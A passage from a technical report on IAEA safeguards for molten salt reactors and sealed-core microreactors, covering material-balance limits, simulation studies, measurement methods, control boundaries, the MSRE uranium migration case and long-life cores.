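An earlier paper, *Limitations of Overall Measurement Error for Molten Salt Reactors* (Higgins, Shoman and Cipiti, 2021), tested this kind of balance on the demonstration reactor. It modelled eight years of operation with uranium enriched to about 5%, continuous refuelling, and continuous removal of gases and some metals. The amount of plutonium was still increasing at the end of the eight years.

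No real data existed, so they took the model's results as the truth and added assumed errors:

| Quantity | Random error | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of salt | 1% | 1% |
| Measured plutonium concentration | 1% | 1% |
| Calculated plutonium concentration | 1% | 4% |

The 4% reflects uncertainty in nuclear data, such as how readily each isotope absorbs neutrons. It may be too high, because a total cannot have a larger percentage error than its least certain component. Higgins and colleagues give errors of 1.12% for plutonium-239 and 3% for plutonium-242, apparently the lowest and highest among the isotopes. Using a lower figure would make little difference here because a systematic error largely cancels between successive balances.

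They simulated nine losses, each of one significant quantity (8 kg of plutonium). Three began early in the fuel's life, three in the middle and three late. In each group, one loss was abrupt and two were more gradual. The average MUF rose above two sigma for the early losses but stayed well within two sigma for the middle and late ones.

Even the early result is less reassuring than it sounds, because with the usual 5% false alarm rate, a loss of exactly two sigma would trigger the alarm only about 64% of the time. The result was also an average over many simulated runs, but inspectors would have only a single series of balances. When Higgins and colleagues plotted individual runs, measurement error made the MUF fluctuate so much that they concluded it was a poor indicator of loss.

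The size of the inventory explains these results. One per cent of 1,200 kg is 12 kg, which is more than a significant quantity (8 kg). To detect a loss of 8 kg reliably, inspectors need a sigma-MUF of about 2.4 kg, or 0.2% of the inventory.

The individual measurements would have to be even more accurate, because each balance uses two of them. If each has a random error of 1%, or 12 kg, their difference has an error of about 17 kg. Even with a perfect model, inspectors could reliably detect only losses of about 56 kg or more, which is seven significant quantities. To bring sigma-MUF down to 2.4 kg, each measurement would need a random error of about 0.14%. If the measurement error is 1%, adding Sandia's assumed 1% random error in the model raises sigma-MUF to about 24 kg and the detectable loss to nearly 80 kg.

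By the same calculation, 8 kg equals two sigma when the reactor contains about 200 kg of plutonium. At the average production rate, the reactor would contain that much about 16 months after starting up, which is consistent with Sandia being able to detect the early loss.

### Better statistics and bigger reactors

In the 2023 study, Shoman and Higgins replaced the two-sigma comparison with a formal test for a trend in successive balances. The table shows the probability of detecting a loss of 8 kg spread over one balance period at the demonstration reactor. They set the false alarm rate at about 5% a year, so a detection rate of 5 to 7% is hardly better than chance.

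| Assumed error | Loss begins after 1 year | After 3 years | After 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100% | 75% | 49% |
| 0.5% | 57% | 7% | 7% |
| 1% | 12% | 6% | 6% |
| 5% | 5% | 7% | 6% |

At 1% error, the new test usually missed the early loss that had stood out in 2021. One likely reason is that it needed a higher threshold to keep false alarms rare over a whole year of repeated balances. At 0.1% error, inspectors would catch every early loss but only about half of the late ones.

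Shoman and Higgins also studied four larger designs. MOSART is a Russian concept for burning plutonium from spent fuel, REBUS is a fast reactor with chloride salt, and MCSFR is a British chloride design from the 1970s. The MSFR would breed uranium-233, which has the same significant quantity as plutonium, 8 kg. The figures assume 1% measurement errors.

| Design | Thermal power (megawatts) | Material | Average sigma-MUF | Reliably detectable loss | Significant quantities |
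|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration reactor | 750 | Plutonium | 26 kg | 86 kg | 11 |
| MOSART | 2,400 | Plutonium | 141 kg | 463 kg | 58 |
| MSFR | 3,000 | Uranium-233 | 63 kg | 207 kg | 26 |
| REBUS | 3,700 | Plutonium | 242 kg | 794 kg | 99 |
| MCSFR | 6,000 | Plutonium | 88 kg | 289 kg | 36 |

Sigma-MUF does not depend on power alone. The MCSFR is the most powerful of the five reactors but has a smaller sigma-MUF than REBUS or MOSART. Shoman and Higgins suggest that designers could make a reactor easier to safeguard by keeping less fissile material in it.

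Detecting a loss also depends on which parts of the reactor the material balance covers. The MSFR has a separate blanket of salt, in which thorium turns into protactinium-233 and then uranium-233. In one group of simulations, the blanket lost 4 kg of protactinium, nearly all it contained. Even with 0.1% errors, the test detected this no more than 14% of the time, because the balance combined the blanket with the much larger inventory in the fuel salt. Separate balances might reveal such a loss, but Shoman and Higgins did not test them.

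They regard all these figures as the best that conventional statistics could achieve. Their simulations left out deposits on pipes, unexpected chemistry and uncertainty about conditions in the core.

### Oak Ridge's comparison of four designs

Oak Ridge asked a similar question about theft under American rules. *Control Boundary Analysis for Liquid-Fueled Molten Salt Reactors* (Chirayath, DeGuire and colleagues, 2025) modelled a 2,250-megawatt breeder, a version of the demonstration reactor, and two fast chloride reactors of 180 and 1,200 megawatts. It simulated four years of operation for the breeder and seven for the others, with steady, realistic and highly variable power in each case.

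Chirayath and colleagues also treated the model's results as the true values, then generated the figures an operator might calculate or measure. In one case they assumed errors of 8% for codes and 5% for measurements, based on experience with light-water reactor fuel and earlier tests of codes. In the other they assumed 1% for both. Errors of even a few per cent produced discrepancies of kilograms, and the uncertainty grew as plutonium built up. The conclusion was the same for all four designs. The researchers advise against relying on a plutonium inventory inside the first molten salt reactors and prefer to monitor what crosses the reactor's boundary.

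The usual detection rule can express the two cases in IAEA terms. If the errors are independent, the difference between a calculated and a measured inventory has an error of 9.4% in the first case and 1.4% in the second.

| Assumed errors | Error in the difference | Largest inventory in which a loss of 8 kg is reliably detectable |
|---|---|---|
| Codes 8%, measurements 5% | 9.4% | about 26 kg |
| Both 1% | 1.4% | about 170 kg |

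Oak Ridge suggests operators might consider an inventory-based approach if both errors fell below 1%. That approach might suit a small reactor, but it would fall far short of the IAEA's goal for a reactor containing 1,200 kg of plutonium.

The simulation is probably too pessimistic in one respect. It drew a new error for the code at every time step, whereas a real code with a wrong nuclear constant would tend to be wrong in the same direction each time. Inspectors who compared increases could cancel some of that error, but the random errors in their own measurements would remain, and those alone are enough to make the material balance ineffective in Sandia's reactor.

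### Three measurements of one salt

To find the total plutonium in a quantity of salt, inspectors need the mass of the salt and the share of it that is plutonium. If the errors in these two figures are independent, an error of 1% in each gives an error of about 1.4% in the total. They don't need the plutonium's isotopes for this, although the isotopes help in checking the reactor model. To find the amount of uranium-235, inspectors need the mass of the salt, the share of it that is uranium, and the share of the uranium that is uranium-235.

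The mass of the salt is difficult to determine because operators cannot weigh it while the reactor is running. They could multiply the salt's volume by its density, but density changes with temperature, and the temperature varies around the loop. Reliable data on salts that contain uranium are recent. The American Nuclear Society's *ORNL completes challenging molten salt property measurements* describes new results from Oak Ridge for sodium chloride with uranium trichloride and for a fluoride mixture. One of the researchers cautioned that developers' salts may have a different composition. Laboratories are also still checking their methods on simpler salts. *Round Robin Measurements of Molten Salt Properties* (2025) reports a comparison by 21 laboratories on two mixtures without uranium.

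Inspectors could also estimate the mass of the salt with a tracer. The operator stirs a known amount of radioactive sodium-22 into the salt and takes a sample. The more diluted the tracer is, the more salt there is. *Uncertainty improvement of 22Na-based radioactive tracer* (2025) describes tests on salt from an electrorefiner, a machine that separates metals from spent fuel. Chemically removing europium-154, a fission product that had interfered with the reading, cut the uncertainty in the sample's sodium-22 activity from 13% to 2%. A 2% error in the salt mass would still put the plutonium estimate off by 24 kg in a reactor containing 1,200 kg.

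For composition, Oak Ridge compared techniques that might measure uranium in fresh fuel salt. The table gives some of the results from *An In Situ Feed Monitoring System for Molten Salt Reactors* (Hogue, Swinney and colleagues, 2025). Readiness for use in molten salt reactors runs from 1 (a basic idea) to 9 (proven equipment).

| Technique | Precision for uranium concentration | Time | Readiness |
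|---|---|---|---|
| Mass spectrometry of a sample | better than 1% | more than 24 hours | 3 |
| K-edge densitometry (X-rays through the pipe) | 0.25–5% | minutes | 1 |
| Hybrid K-edge densitometry of a sample | 0.5–3% | minutes | 1 |
| Electrochemical sensor in the salt | 1–4% | seconds | 5 |
| Laser-induced breakdown spectroscopy | 2–10% | seconds | 4 |

These ranges come from published work, much of it outside molten salt reactors, and they apply to uranium in unirradiated salt. Plutonium in irradiated salt is scarcer and is mixed with intensely radioactive fission products. No method that gives an answer within minutes has a range that extends down to 0.14%.

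Laboratory analysis of a sample is the most precise option. Hogue and Dion expect well-mixed salt to be uniform, so a small sample should represent the whole. But sampling misses deposits on the pipes and salt that has frozen elsewhere. A team at Idaho National Laboratory is developing faster ways to dissolve radioactive chloride salt and separate its elements for analysis. In *Rapid Analytical Methodology for Chloride Molten Salt Reactor Safeguards and Process Monitoring*, Snow, Squires and colleagues report recovering more than 95% of the uranium. That figure is a chemical yield, and the accuracy of the final result depends on how well the laboratory corrects for the losses.

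Electrochemical sensors are closest to use inside a reactor. They pass a current through the salt and measure the response, which indicates how much uranium is present. *Flow Enhanced Electrochemical Sensor Performance in Complex Salt Systems* (2026) describes tests in 2025 in an engineering-scale plant that makes fuel salt and in a flowing salt rich in uranium chloride. Oak Ridge has also tracked changes in molten salt in real time, using a laser to turn a tiny amount of it into glowing plasma (Chemical Online, 2025). The light reveals both elements and isotopes, but the precision in the table is too low for a plutonium balance.

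Caesium-137 is a less reliable measure of burnup in molten salt than in a pebble, because some of the xenon that would decay into caesium escapes from the salt first. The salt is also a mixture of fuel added at different times, so it has no single history to reconstruct.

### Measuring the feed first

Oak Ridge is focusing on fresh salt as it enters the reactor, where radiation is low. Its planned system would combine a scale for the mass of salt, K-edge densitometry for the uranium concentration and gamma-ray spectroscopy for the enrichment. K-edge densitometry works because uranium absorbs X-rays much more strongly just above a certain energy than just below it. The size of this jump in absorption gives the amount of uranium in the beam. Hogue and colleagues chose these methods partly because the concentration and enrichment instruments can work from outside the pipe, whereas a sampling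 port would create another route for removing material.

In 2025 the team tried four kinds of gamma-ray detector at TerraPower, an American reactor company, on a test loop that circulates salt containing depleted uranium. As of August it was still analysing the data and had not yet tested K-edge densitometry on uranium-bearing salt samples or put the whole system on a working loop.

A feed monitor could show whether the operator added less uranium than it declared, or secretly added extra material to make more plutonium. It would also give the reactor model a more reliable starting point, but it could not measure the plutonium that forms later.

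### What could test the codes?

For light-water reactors, scientists have spent decades comparing calculated amounts of plutonium with chemical analyses of spent fuel. Few such comparisons exist for molten salt reactor codes, which must also account for the fuel moving, the operator adding uranium and some elements leaving the salt.

The main historical example is Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Molten Salt Reactor Experiment, which ran from 1965 to 1969 at about 8 megawatts, first on uranium-235 and then on uranium-233. The laboratory drew up uranium balances for both fuels and studied salt lost through leakage. Those records are useful, but the reactor was about a hundredth the size of the demonstration design and did not build up plutonium from low-enriched uranium in the same way. China started a 2-megawatt test reactor in 2023, but at that power it can also make very little plutonium.

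Chloride fuels have been studied even less. Hogue, Luciano and colleagues (2024) point out in *Planning for Material Control and Accounting at Liquid-Fueled Molten Salt Reactors* that past work has not focused on the data for neutron absorption in chlorine because they hardly matter in a light-water reactor. Sandia estimated that nuclear data alone cause an error of at least about 4% for slow-neutron designs but only about 0.25% for fast ones. The fast-reactor figure may be low partly because several of these reactors start with a large amount of plutonium, which leaves the model less to predict. Hogue and Dion warn that nuclear data for fast neutrons are less well tested, so the true error could be larger than the estimate.

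Researchers have had little fuel to work with. *Irradiation of an enriched uranium NaCl-UCl3 fuel salt* describes a recent experiment at Idaho in which 13 cubic centimetres of salt spent 390 hours in a research reactor. The salt reached a burnup of 0.196 gigawatt-days per tonne, about 1% of what the demonstration reactor's fuel would reach in eight years. The uranium was 93% uranium-235, so there was little uranium-238 to turn into plutonium. The experiment could help researchers understand how the salt behaves, but it was a poor test of plutonium predictions.

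More data should come from the Molten Chloride Reactor Experiment, which Southern Company and TerraPower plan to build at Idaho National Laboratory. Developers can test instruments before the reactor is built, using a loop of circulating chloride salt at the laboratory. The loop made its first test run in early 2025, according to Nuclear News' *Molten salt test loop at INL means real-time data on sensors* (2025).

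Errors in nuclear data could affect both the calculated and the measured amounts of plutonium. Hogue (2025) notes in *Multi-Physics Code Prediction of Nuclear Material Quantities for Advanced Reactor Safeguards* that some radiation measurements also depend on nuclear data, such as how many neutrons the salt gives off when alpha particles strike it. Inspectors might then struggle to tell whether a discrepancy came from bad data or from a diversion. States report plutonium to the IAEA in grams, but the uncertainty in a molten salt reactor could be tens of kilograms.

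Hogue recommends irradiating salt and analysing it chemically to check the codes directly. Oak Ridge also expects operators to improve their codes with measurements from the first commercial reactors (Chirayath, DeGuire and Hogue, 2026, *Material Control and Accounting (MC&A) for Liquid-Fueled Molten Salt Reactors*). That carries a risk for IAEA safeguards, because if a state removed plutonium from the start and the operator adjusted the code to match what remained, the code would then predict the smaller amount. Inspectors would need a code already tested on another reactor, or independent evidence that no plutonium had left this one while the operator was collecting the data.

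## What can replace a material balance inside a molten salt reactor?

If inspectors cannot detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium by measuring the fuel in a molten salt reactor, they can try to show that no fuel has left it. Hogue and Dion call this the "black box" approach. Inspectors measure what enters and leaves the reactor, and use seals and cameras to show that nothing else has moved. Hogue and Dion also describe the alternative of tracking the nuclear material through every part of the plant, including the reactor. Oak Ridge has since turned the black box idea into a more detailed plan for American operators, with controls at the openings in a "control boundary" around the reactor.

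### Measuring only what enters and leaves

The black box approach resembles safeguards at a light-water reactor, which Hogue and Dion see as its main advantage because existing equipment might need only minor changes. Fresh salt is also the easiest fuel to measure.

The difficulty comes when salt leaves the reactor, because a tank of drained salt could be short of plutonium without looking any different. An unopened spent fuel assembly still contains its plutonium. For salt, inspectors would have to compare the measured amount with a calculated one, and nobody has yet tested the codes that calculate it well enough against an operating reactor.

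Draining the system would also be too infrequent to meet the IAEA's timeliness goal, which is three months for plutonium in irradiated fuel. Hogue and Dion expect operators to drain the whole system perhaps once every few years. Between drains, the IAEA would depend entirely on its seals, cameras and monitors. If they failed, inspectors might wait years to measure the fuel, and even then the measurement error could hide a significant quantity.

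### Tracking the material through the plant

An operator has to monitor the salt's flow, temperature and chemistry anyway to run the reactor safely. Hogue and Dion suggest using these data, together with samples and radiation measurements, to track the nuclear material. This could reveal a loss sooner than a measurement at the next drain, and could also show where the loss happened.

The closest precedent is the tank monitoring at Rokkasho, where software checks that liquid leaving one tank arrives in the next. Garrett and colleagues suggest similar monitoring where a salt reactor takes in fresh fuel, where salt moves between the core and the cleaning equipment, and where salt is removed as waste. This monitoring could reveal an unrecorded transfer even if nobody knew exactly how much plutonium was in the reactor.

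But a reprocessing plant can stop and flush parts of its process to take stock, and Garrett and colleagues are unsure whether a commercial salt reactor could do the same. The instruments would also have to survive greater heat and radiation, in places that IAEA technicians could rarely reach. The agency has some experience with molten salt at South Korean laboratories that study pyroprocessing, a way of treating spent fuel in hot salt. It monitors the electric current to the separation equipment there and uses neutron detectors to track material. Garrett and colleagues think these systems would be of limited use at a reactor.

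Hogue and Dion also propose starting with the black box and adding measurements inside the plant to test the reactor codes. Operators and inspectors could switch to material balances once the codes were accurate enough. Until then, the measurements would provide supporting evidence, but the IAEA would still have to meet its goals through containment and surveillance.

### Three areas and nine openings

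Oak Ridge's plan, which Hogue and colleagues set out in 2024, divides the plant into three material balance areas:

1. In the fresh fuel area, the operator stores and prepares salt, takes stock periodically and calculates the inventory difference.
2. In the reactor area, which includes the core and the fuel salt loop, the operator monitors the boundary and does not rely on a balance.
3. In the irradiated salt and waste area, the operator goes back to periodic stocktaking.

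The boundary around the reactor area should follow a physical barrier where possible, such as the thick radiation shield that protects staff. Hogue and colleagues recommend at least two independent measures to prevent or detect removal of nuclear material along every plausible path. *MC&A for Molten Salt Reactors* (Hogue, 2026) describes the plan as traditional accounting outside the reactor and control at the reactor.

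*Material Control and Accounting for Liquid-Fueled Molten Salt Reactors* (Shah, Hogue and colleagues, 2024) examines the openings through which someone might remove fuel. Chirayath and colleagues (2025) list nine kinds of opening. Only approved readers can see Oak Ridge's detailed choice of controls, so the table gives only the general types in the public reports.

| Opening | Is fuel expected to pass? | General type of control |
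|---|---|---|
| Fresh fuel feed line | Yes, inward | Flow, weight, level or radiation measurements |
| Irradiated fuel removal line | Yes, outward | Flow, weight, level or radiation measurements |
| Sampling line | Yes, in small amounts | Flow, weight, level or radiation measurements |
| Equipment hatch | No | Two different seals, or a seal and a camera |
| Personnel airlock | No | Electronic seal and surveillance that record who enters |
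| Off-gas line | No | Filters inside the boundary; perhaps no further control |
| Cover gas line, which supplies inert gas | No | Safety or operating instruments that would reveal fuel |
| Coolant salt line in | No | Safety or operating instruments that would reveal fuel |
| Coolant salt line out | No | Safety or operating instruments that would reveal fuel |

The plan replaces a very difficult measurement with several easier ones. At six of the nine openings, any fuel would be a warning sign. Irradiated salt is intensely radioactive, so a fairly simple detector should register it unless someone has shielded it heavily.

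The sampling line is harder to monitor because small amounts of fuel leave through it legitimately. If someone took 8 kg of plutonium over a year by enlarging a daily sample, each sample would contain about 22 g of extra plutonium. Near the end of the demonstration reactor's fuel life, that is one part in 55,000 of the plutonium in the salt. The instruments would have to measure each sample, because the change in the reactor would be far too small to detect.

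The plan only postpones the accounting problem at the removal line. When the operator drains the reactor, someone has to measure a large amount of plutonium, and the measurement error may exceed a significant quantity. The main evidence that no plutonium is missing would still be the record from the boundary.

Chirayath and colleagues (2025) examined hypothetical thefts through the feed, sampling and removal lines, and concluded that the controls they had selected were robust enough to tell approved movements of fuel from unapproved ones. Their analysis was qualitative, so it does not show how often the controls would catch a theft or raise a false alarm. The method for identifying diversion paths was still listed as "proposed" in an August 2026 conference programme from the American Nuclear Society (ANS, 2026).

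The 2025 study also covers the option of merging some of the areas. A single area for fresh fuel and the reactor would require fewer reports, but the operator would no longer have to take stock of fuel on its way into the reactor. That would make it easier to divert fuel from the feed line or to add undeclared material. One area for the whole plant would reduce reporting further, but would make it harder to relate one year's stock to the next unless the operator kept separate internal accounts.

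### Reporting fuel that nobody can measure

American operators must report their nuclear material to a national database even if they cannot measure what is in the reactor. In a May 2026 presentation, Chirayath and colleagues gave three options:

- **Measure the fuel during operation.** The report would reflect the actual salt, but at a large reactor the error could be tens of kilograms of plutonium.
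- **Calculate the contents with a reactor code.** This would give a figure for every reporting date, but the code might be wrong. It would also show the expected amount of plutonium even if someone had removed some.
- **Report the fuel as it entered, until it leaves and someone measures it.** The receipts could be accurate, but the books would list fresh uranium that had partly fissioned or turned into plutonium.

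Under the third option, the demonstration reactor could accumulate more than a tonne of plutonium over eight years without any of it appearing in the accounts. It would all appear at once when the operator drained the salt, with no earlier figure to compare it with. Chirayath and colleagues ask in the 2025 study whether yearly reports are worthwhile when the operator cannot determine the quantities.

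For the IAEA, the calculated figure looks the most useful of the three, because inspectors could test it against samples. It is also the closest to current practice at light-water reactors. The operator would also have to report its uncertainty, since a salt reactor has no intact assemblies to back up the calculation.

### Would the boundary work against a state?

Oak Ridge designed the boundary to detect theft, and both Shah and colleagues and the 2025 study state that they did not address international safeguards. The layout could still help the IAEA, because its inspectors also want as few openings as possible.

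Shah and colleagues suggest that operators could treat security cameras and access restrictions as part of their controls. The IAEA could not rely on either when the state might be the adversary, so it would need its own equipment, or a protected copy of the operator's signals, at every opening that mattered. Those openings include the coolant and gas lines, where the Oak Ridge plan relies on instruments the operator installs for other purposes.

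A state could also add an opening that is not on the drawings. Inspectors would have to compare the pipework with the declared design during construction, before radiation made the area inaccessible. Garrett and colleagues warn that enclosed or modular vessels could prevent this check if the IAEA had no access while they were being built. *U.S.–UK Bi-Lateral Collaboration on Safeguards Analysis*, by Scott, Atkinson and colleagues, suggests additional monitors around the site to detect salt leaving by an undeclared route.

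A state might put undeclared material into the reactor to make plutonium, whereas a thief would only take material out. Scott and colleagues point out that replacement graphite or metal parts could contain uranium targets. So could equipment near the heat exchanger, where the circulating fuel still gives off some neutrons. A camera at the hatch would show a new part going in, but not what was inside it, so the IAEA would need to inspect or measure parts entering and leaving the reactor.

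Scott and colleagues consider repeated small removals of fuel one of the hardest cases for safeguards, and much easier to carry out with liquid fuel than with solid fuel. As at a CANDU reactor, inspectors would depend on an unbroken record of everything that crossed the boundary. If the record had a gap, they could sample the salt to check its composition, but they could not measure the total plutonium accurately enough to rule out the loss of 8 kg.

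The boundary is therefore a reasonable starting point for IAEA safeguards, but Oak Ridge's favourable assessment applies only to theft. Nobody has publicly shown that a version under IAEA control would work against a state.

### Looking for fuel left in the equipment

Even if no salt crosses the boundary, some nuclear material may stay in the equipment as holdup, and a measurement of the drained salt would miss it. As at Tokai, an operator might misjudge whether missing material was deposited in the equipment or lost.

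Chirayath and colleagues propose fixed radiation detectors at places where deposits are likely. Each would view one piece of equipment through a narrow opening in its shielding. A computer would remove the background from each detector's reading by subtracting the average reading of the others. A lasting rise at one detector would then suggest a deposit there. The detectors would count all gamma rays together, so they could help locate a deposit but could not show how much plutonium it contained. Fission products that settle without any plutonium could cause a similar rise.

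During a shutdown, the operator would flush the system and measure the suspected deposits with more precise gamma-ray and neutron detectors. Radiation from the surrounding metal would interfere with the measurement. In 1985, sixteen years after Oak Ridge shut down its small experimental salt reactor, the radiation level in the vessel was still about 22 grays an hour, enough for a fatal dose within an hour.

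An old pump or filter may still contain fuel when it leaves the boundary. Chirayath and colleagues suggest that the operator could leave such a part inside the boundary until its radiation fell, move it out in a shielded cask and measure it later, or take it straight to a shielded room with remotely operated detectors. The IAEA would need to seal or watch the part until it could verify the measurement.

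Equipment in uranium and plutonium plants typically retains 10 to 50 g of process material per square metre of surface after routine cleaning, according to figures cited by Shah and colleagues. At that rate, 1,000 square metres of surface in a salt reactor would retain at most 50 kg of salt, only a small part of it plutonium. They caution that conditions in a salt reactor are very different. In the main historical case, chemical changes moved far more material than an ordinary surface film would hold.

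### Half the uranium left the salt

When Oak Ridge shut down the Molten Salt Reactor Experiment in 1969, it drained the salt into tanks and let it solidify. Records differ slightly on how much uranium the fuel salt contained. *Criticality safety study of the MSRE auxiliary charcoal bed* gives 36.3 kg, while the National Academies' *Radiolysis and Nuclear Reactions* gives 37.1 kg, plus 0.5 kg in a separate batch of salt used to flush the system. About 84% of the uranium was uranium-233.

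Radiation slowly broke down the solid salt and released fluorine. Until 1989, the operators warmed the salt every year so that the fluorine would recombine with it. But some of the fluorine reacted with uranium in the salt to form uranium hexafluoride, which vaporizes easily. The gas spread into the off-gas pipes, and some of it reached a charcoal bed outside the main reactor building.

A gas sample in spring 1994 revealed the problem, although the National Academies report that the staff had stopped the annual heating partly because they had already seen signs of moving uranium. The estimate of the loss then grew:

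| Estimate | Uranium outside the fuel salt |
|---|---|
| National Academies, early estimate | 4.4 kg: 2.6 kg on the charcoal and at least 1.8 kg as gas |
| Peretz and colleagues, about 1998 | About half of 37.6 kg, or roughly 19 kg |

The later figure, from *Removal of Uranium and Salt from the Molten Salt Reactor Experiment* by Peretz, Rushton and colleagues, corresponds to about 16 kg of uranium-233, or two significant quantities. The early estimate was less than half a significant quantity. Measuring the gas pressure could not show the full amount, because solid uranium hexafluoride can collect on cold surfaces without raising the pressure further. Solid plugs also blocked some of the pipes.

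Most of the uranium was still in the plant's tanks and pipes, and none had been stolen. But an inspector who had sealed the salt tanks in 1969 and relied on the original records could have been wrong about where two significant quantities were. Inspectors would have had to extend the boundary beyond the tanks to include the off-gas pipes and the charcoal bed, or monitor the line leading to them.

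Scott and colleagues write that experience with this reactor gave no evidence of uranium or plutonium in the off-gas system. They cite a 1970 report, so this may be true of the reactor's operation, but it is not true of the stored salt. Shah and colleagues would allow an operator to leave the off-gas line without further controls if filters inside the boundary captured any fuel. Given the 1994 discovery, the operator should also have to show that the filters would still do so after shutdown.

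The same chemistry would not necessarily occur in every reactor. The uranium moved while solid fluoride salt sat in storage for decades, and much of the newer work concerns hot, circulating salt or chlorides. Operators could also remove the uranium from old salt, or store the salt with a material that absorbs fluorine. The case still shows that sealing a container is not enough if the material can leave through a connected pipe.

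### Traces that diversion might leave in the salt

Diversion might also change the mixture of isotopes in the salt. *Exploring diversion-pathway analysis of a generic molten-salt fast reactor* (2025), a study from Idaho National Laboratory, simulated normal operation and three kinds of diversion. One slowly removed uranium in fuel salt, and the other two chemically extracted plutonium or uranium.

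The levels of five isotopes showed statistically significant differences between the diversion cases and normal operation. All five emit gamma rays that a detector could look for, and they were still present after the diversion. If the differences also appeared in a real reactor, inspectors might find evidence of a diversion that happened while their cameras or monitors were not working.

The simulation had a known normal case for comparison. In a real reactor, changes in power, fuel additions and salt cleaning would also alter the isotopes, and inspectors would have to separate those effects from diversion. If a state removed material from the start, inspectors might never observe normal operation. *Exploring Acquisition-Pathway Analysis of a Generic Molten-Salt Fast Reactor* (Stewart, 2025), a related paper from the IAEA, also uses reactor modelling to look for signs of diversion. Inspectors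 could use such signs to decide when to investigate, but they would still need the boundary monitors.

### Thorium and chemical separation on site

The black box works best when fuel enters once, stays in the reactor and leaves once. Some designs would instead process the salt chemically while the reactor runs. Nuclear material would then keep crossing the box's boundary, unless the boundary also enclosed a small chemical plant.

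The lithium fluoride thorium reactor, designed by the American company Flibe Energy, has a thorium blanket that produces protactinium-233, which decays into uranium-233 with a half-life of about 27 days. The plant continuously removes protactinium from the blanket and keeps it in a separate tank while it decays. Reed, Evans and Kovacic (2022), in *Safeguards for the Lithium Fluoride Thorium Reactor*, point out that nearly pure uranium-233 would accumulate in that tank, outside the reactor vessel.

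Flibe's planned commercial reactor would have a thermal power of about 600 megawatts, so it would fission roughly 0.6 kg of fuel a day. To replace that fuel, it would have to produce at least as much uranium-233, or about one significant quantity every two weeks. Inspectors would need to monitor the decay tank and the separation equipment almost continuously.

Reed and colleagues recommended replacing the single large tank with several smaller ones, processing the blanket in batches, and limiting access to the equipment that extracts the uranium. With batches, inspectors could measure a definite quantity before the operator moved it. Flibe revised its design in 2021 after these recommendations.

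### Which reactors will the IAEA face first?

The IAEA had never applied safeguards to a molten salt reactor when Garrett and colleagues reviewed its experience in 2021. In November 2025, McComb reported that the agency was discussing safeguards with the designers of several advanced reactors, including molten salt reactors. It also wanted to develop model approaches that would give designers standard guidance. McComb listed several difficulties, including on-site fuel production, refuelling during operation, and residues left in emptied containers.

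Canada could be one of the first non-nuclear-weapon states to need such an approach. Moltex (2023) described plans for a salt reactor and a spent fuel recycling plant at Point Lepreau in New Brunswick. The reactor would keep its liquid fuel in separate assemblies that inspectors could count. The recycling plant would be harder to verify, because spent fuel that inspectors had counted would become bulk material there. Moltex argues that the process cannot separate plutonium from certain other radioactive elements, and that the plant's small, shielded rooms would suit seals and cameras.

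European companies are also developing designs. *Safeguards assessments of Molten Salt Reactors* (Mishra, Branger and colleagues, 2024) uses the compact reactor from the Danish company Seaborg as a test case. Shah and colleagues place it, and a design from the Dutch company Thorizon, among those that would not add fuel during operation. This should simplify a control boundary, because the operator would not need a feed line while the reactor was running. The IAEA's obligations will depend on where a company builds its reactor, not where it designed it.

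The most advanced molten salt projects may give the IAEA little direct experience of safeguarding these reactors, because they are in the United States and China, nuclear-weapon states that do not have to place them under IAEA safeguards. The US Department of Energy approved a safety design agreement for a molten salt project in summer 2026 (Wiseman, 2026, *Molten Salt Nuclear Reactors Reach U.S. Milestone, Continue Global Progress*). China's 2-megawatt test reactor, TMSR-LF1, has been running since 2023, and in November 2025 the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced that it had converted thorium into uranium fuel.

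## How can inspectors verify a core that stays sealed for years?

The makers of some small reactors intend to load the fuel once and keep the core closed for years, whereas fuel in a molten salt reactor may pass through several openings while the plant runs. Many of these sealed-core reactors are microreactors, which produce no more than about 10 megawatts of electricity. Maheras (2026) lists planned refuelling intervals of four to six years for Radiant's Kaleidos, eight for Westinghouse's eVinci, at least ten for Oklo's Aurora and 20 for Nano Nuclear's Kronos. Toshiba planned to run its older 4S design for 30 years.

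These cores hold far less material than a large reactor's, but the amount still matters for safeguards. The eVinci has a thermal power of 15 megawatts, so it would fission about 44 kg of fuel in eight years at full power. Kronos would fission about 73 kg in 20 years even at 10 megawatts, the lowest thermal power Maheras lists. A reactor stops long before it has used up its fissile material, so either core would probably start with about one significant quantity of uranium-235 (75 kg) or more.

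### One object, checked once

Inspectors seal ordinary reactor cores as well. In its guidance for reactor designers, the IAEA prefers to put the seals on the slab or shield above the vessel, not on the vessel. The seals normally stay in place until inspectors check the fuel at the next refuelling, which is every year or two at most plants. SCK CEN's *Analysis of safeguards verification challenges for long-life Small Modular Reactor cores*, a project notice from the Belgian nuclear research centre, treats the effect of a ten-year interval as an open question.

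A long-sealed core makes diversion harder because, as at a light-water reactor, the operator would have to shut down the reactor and open the vessel to remove fuel. Any fuel handling would also stand out at a site where none normally happens for years, whereas a bundle diverted from a CANDU reactor might pass for one of the day's normal transfers. While the core is sealed, however, inspectors can count it as one object but cannot look inside to confirm that it still contains the declared fuel.

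Inspectors verify the contents of a sealed core once, before the vessel closes, so that check has to be thorough. At an ordinary reactor, they test fresh fuel mainly for gross defects, meaning items with all or most of the material missing. A partial defect, such as an assembly with some of its rods replaced, is harder to find and could go unnoticed in a sealed core for 20 years. Once the vessel is closed, inspectors rely on an unbroken record, which has to cover any journey from a factory. *Maintaining End-to-End Safeguards Continuity-of-Knowledge* (Tsvetkov, Reyes and Sabharwall, 2022) explores a set of sensors for that journey.

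The first check also cannot cover plutonium, because fresh uranium fuel contains none. The operator would calculate the plutonium later, as at other reactors. *Technical and Regulatory Considerations for Microreactor NDA Measurements* (Weinmann-Smith, Sagadevan and Browne, Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2021) examines whether American operators would need to measure the fuel in a sealed core for their own inventories, and how they could do it. The paper concerns national accounting rules, but an IAEA inspector would face the same physical obstacle to measuring the fuel.

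### Material that is difficult to access

The IAEA already has a category, "difficult to access", for nuclear material that inspectors do not expect to see again. Its Deputy Director General for Safeguards can apply it to a storage place if the contents are hard to reach and any attempt to reach them is easy to detect. The IAEA describes the category in its guidance on spent fuel stores, where the obvious example is an underground repository. A sealed core seems to meet both conditions, but people work around a reactor and maintain it, so they have more chances to disturb the safeguards equipment than they would at a closed repository.

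For difficult-to-access material, the IAEA tries to complete every necessary measurement before closure. It also examines the site before concrete is poured to check for hidden access from below. It recommends dual containment and surveillance after closure, with two independent devices on every diversion path, a rule that also applied to the PBMR core.

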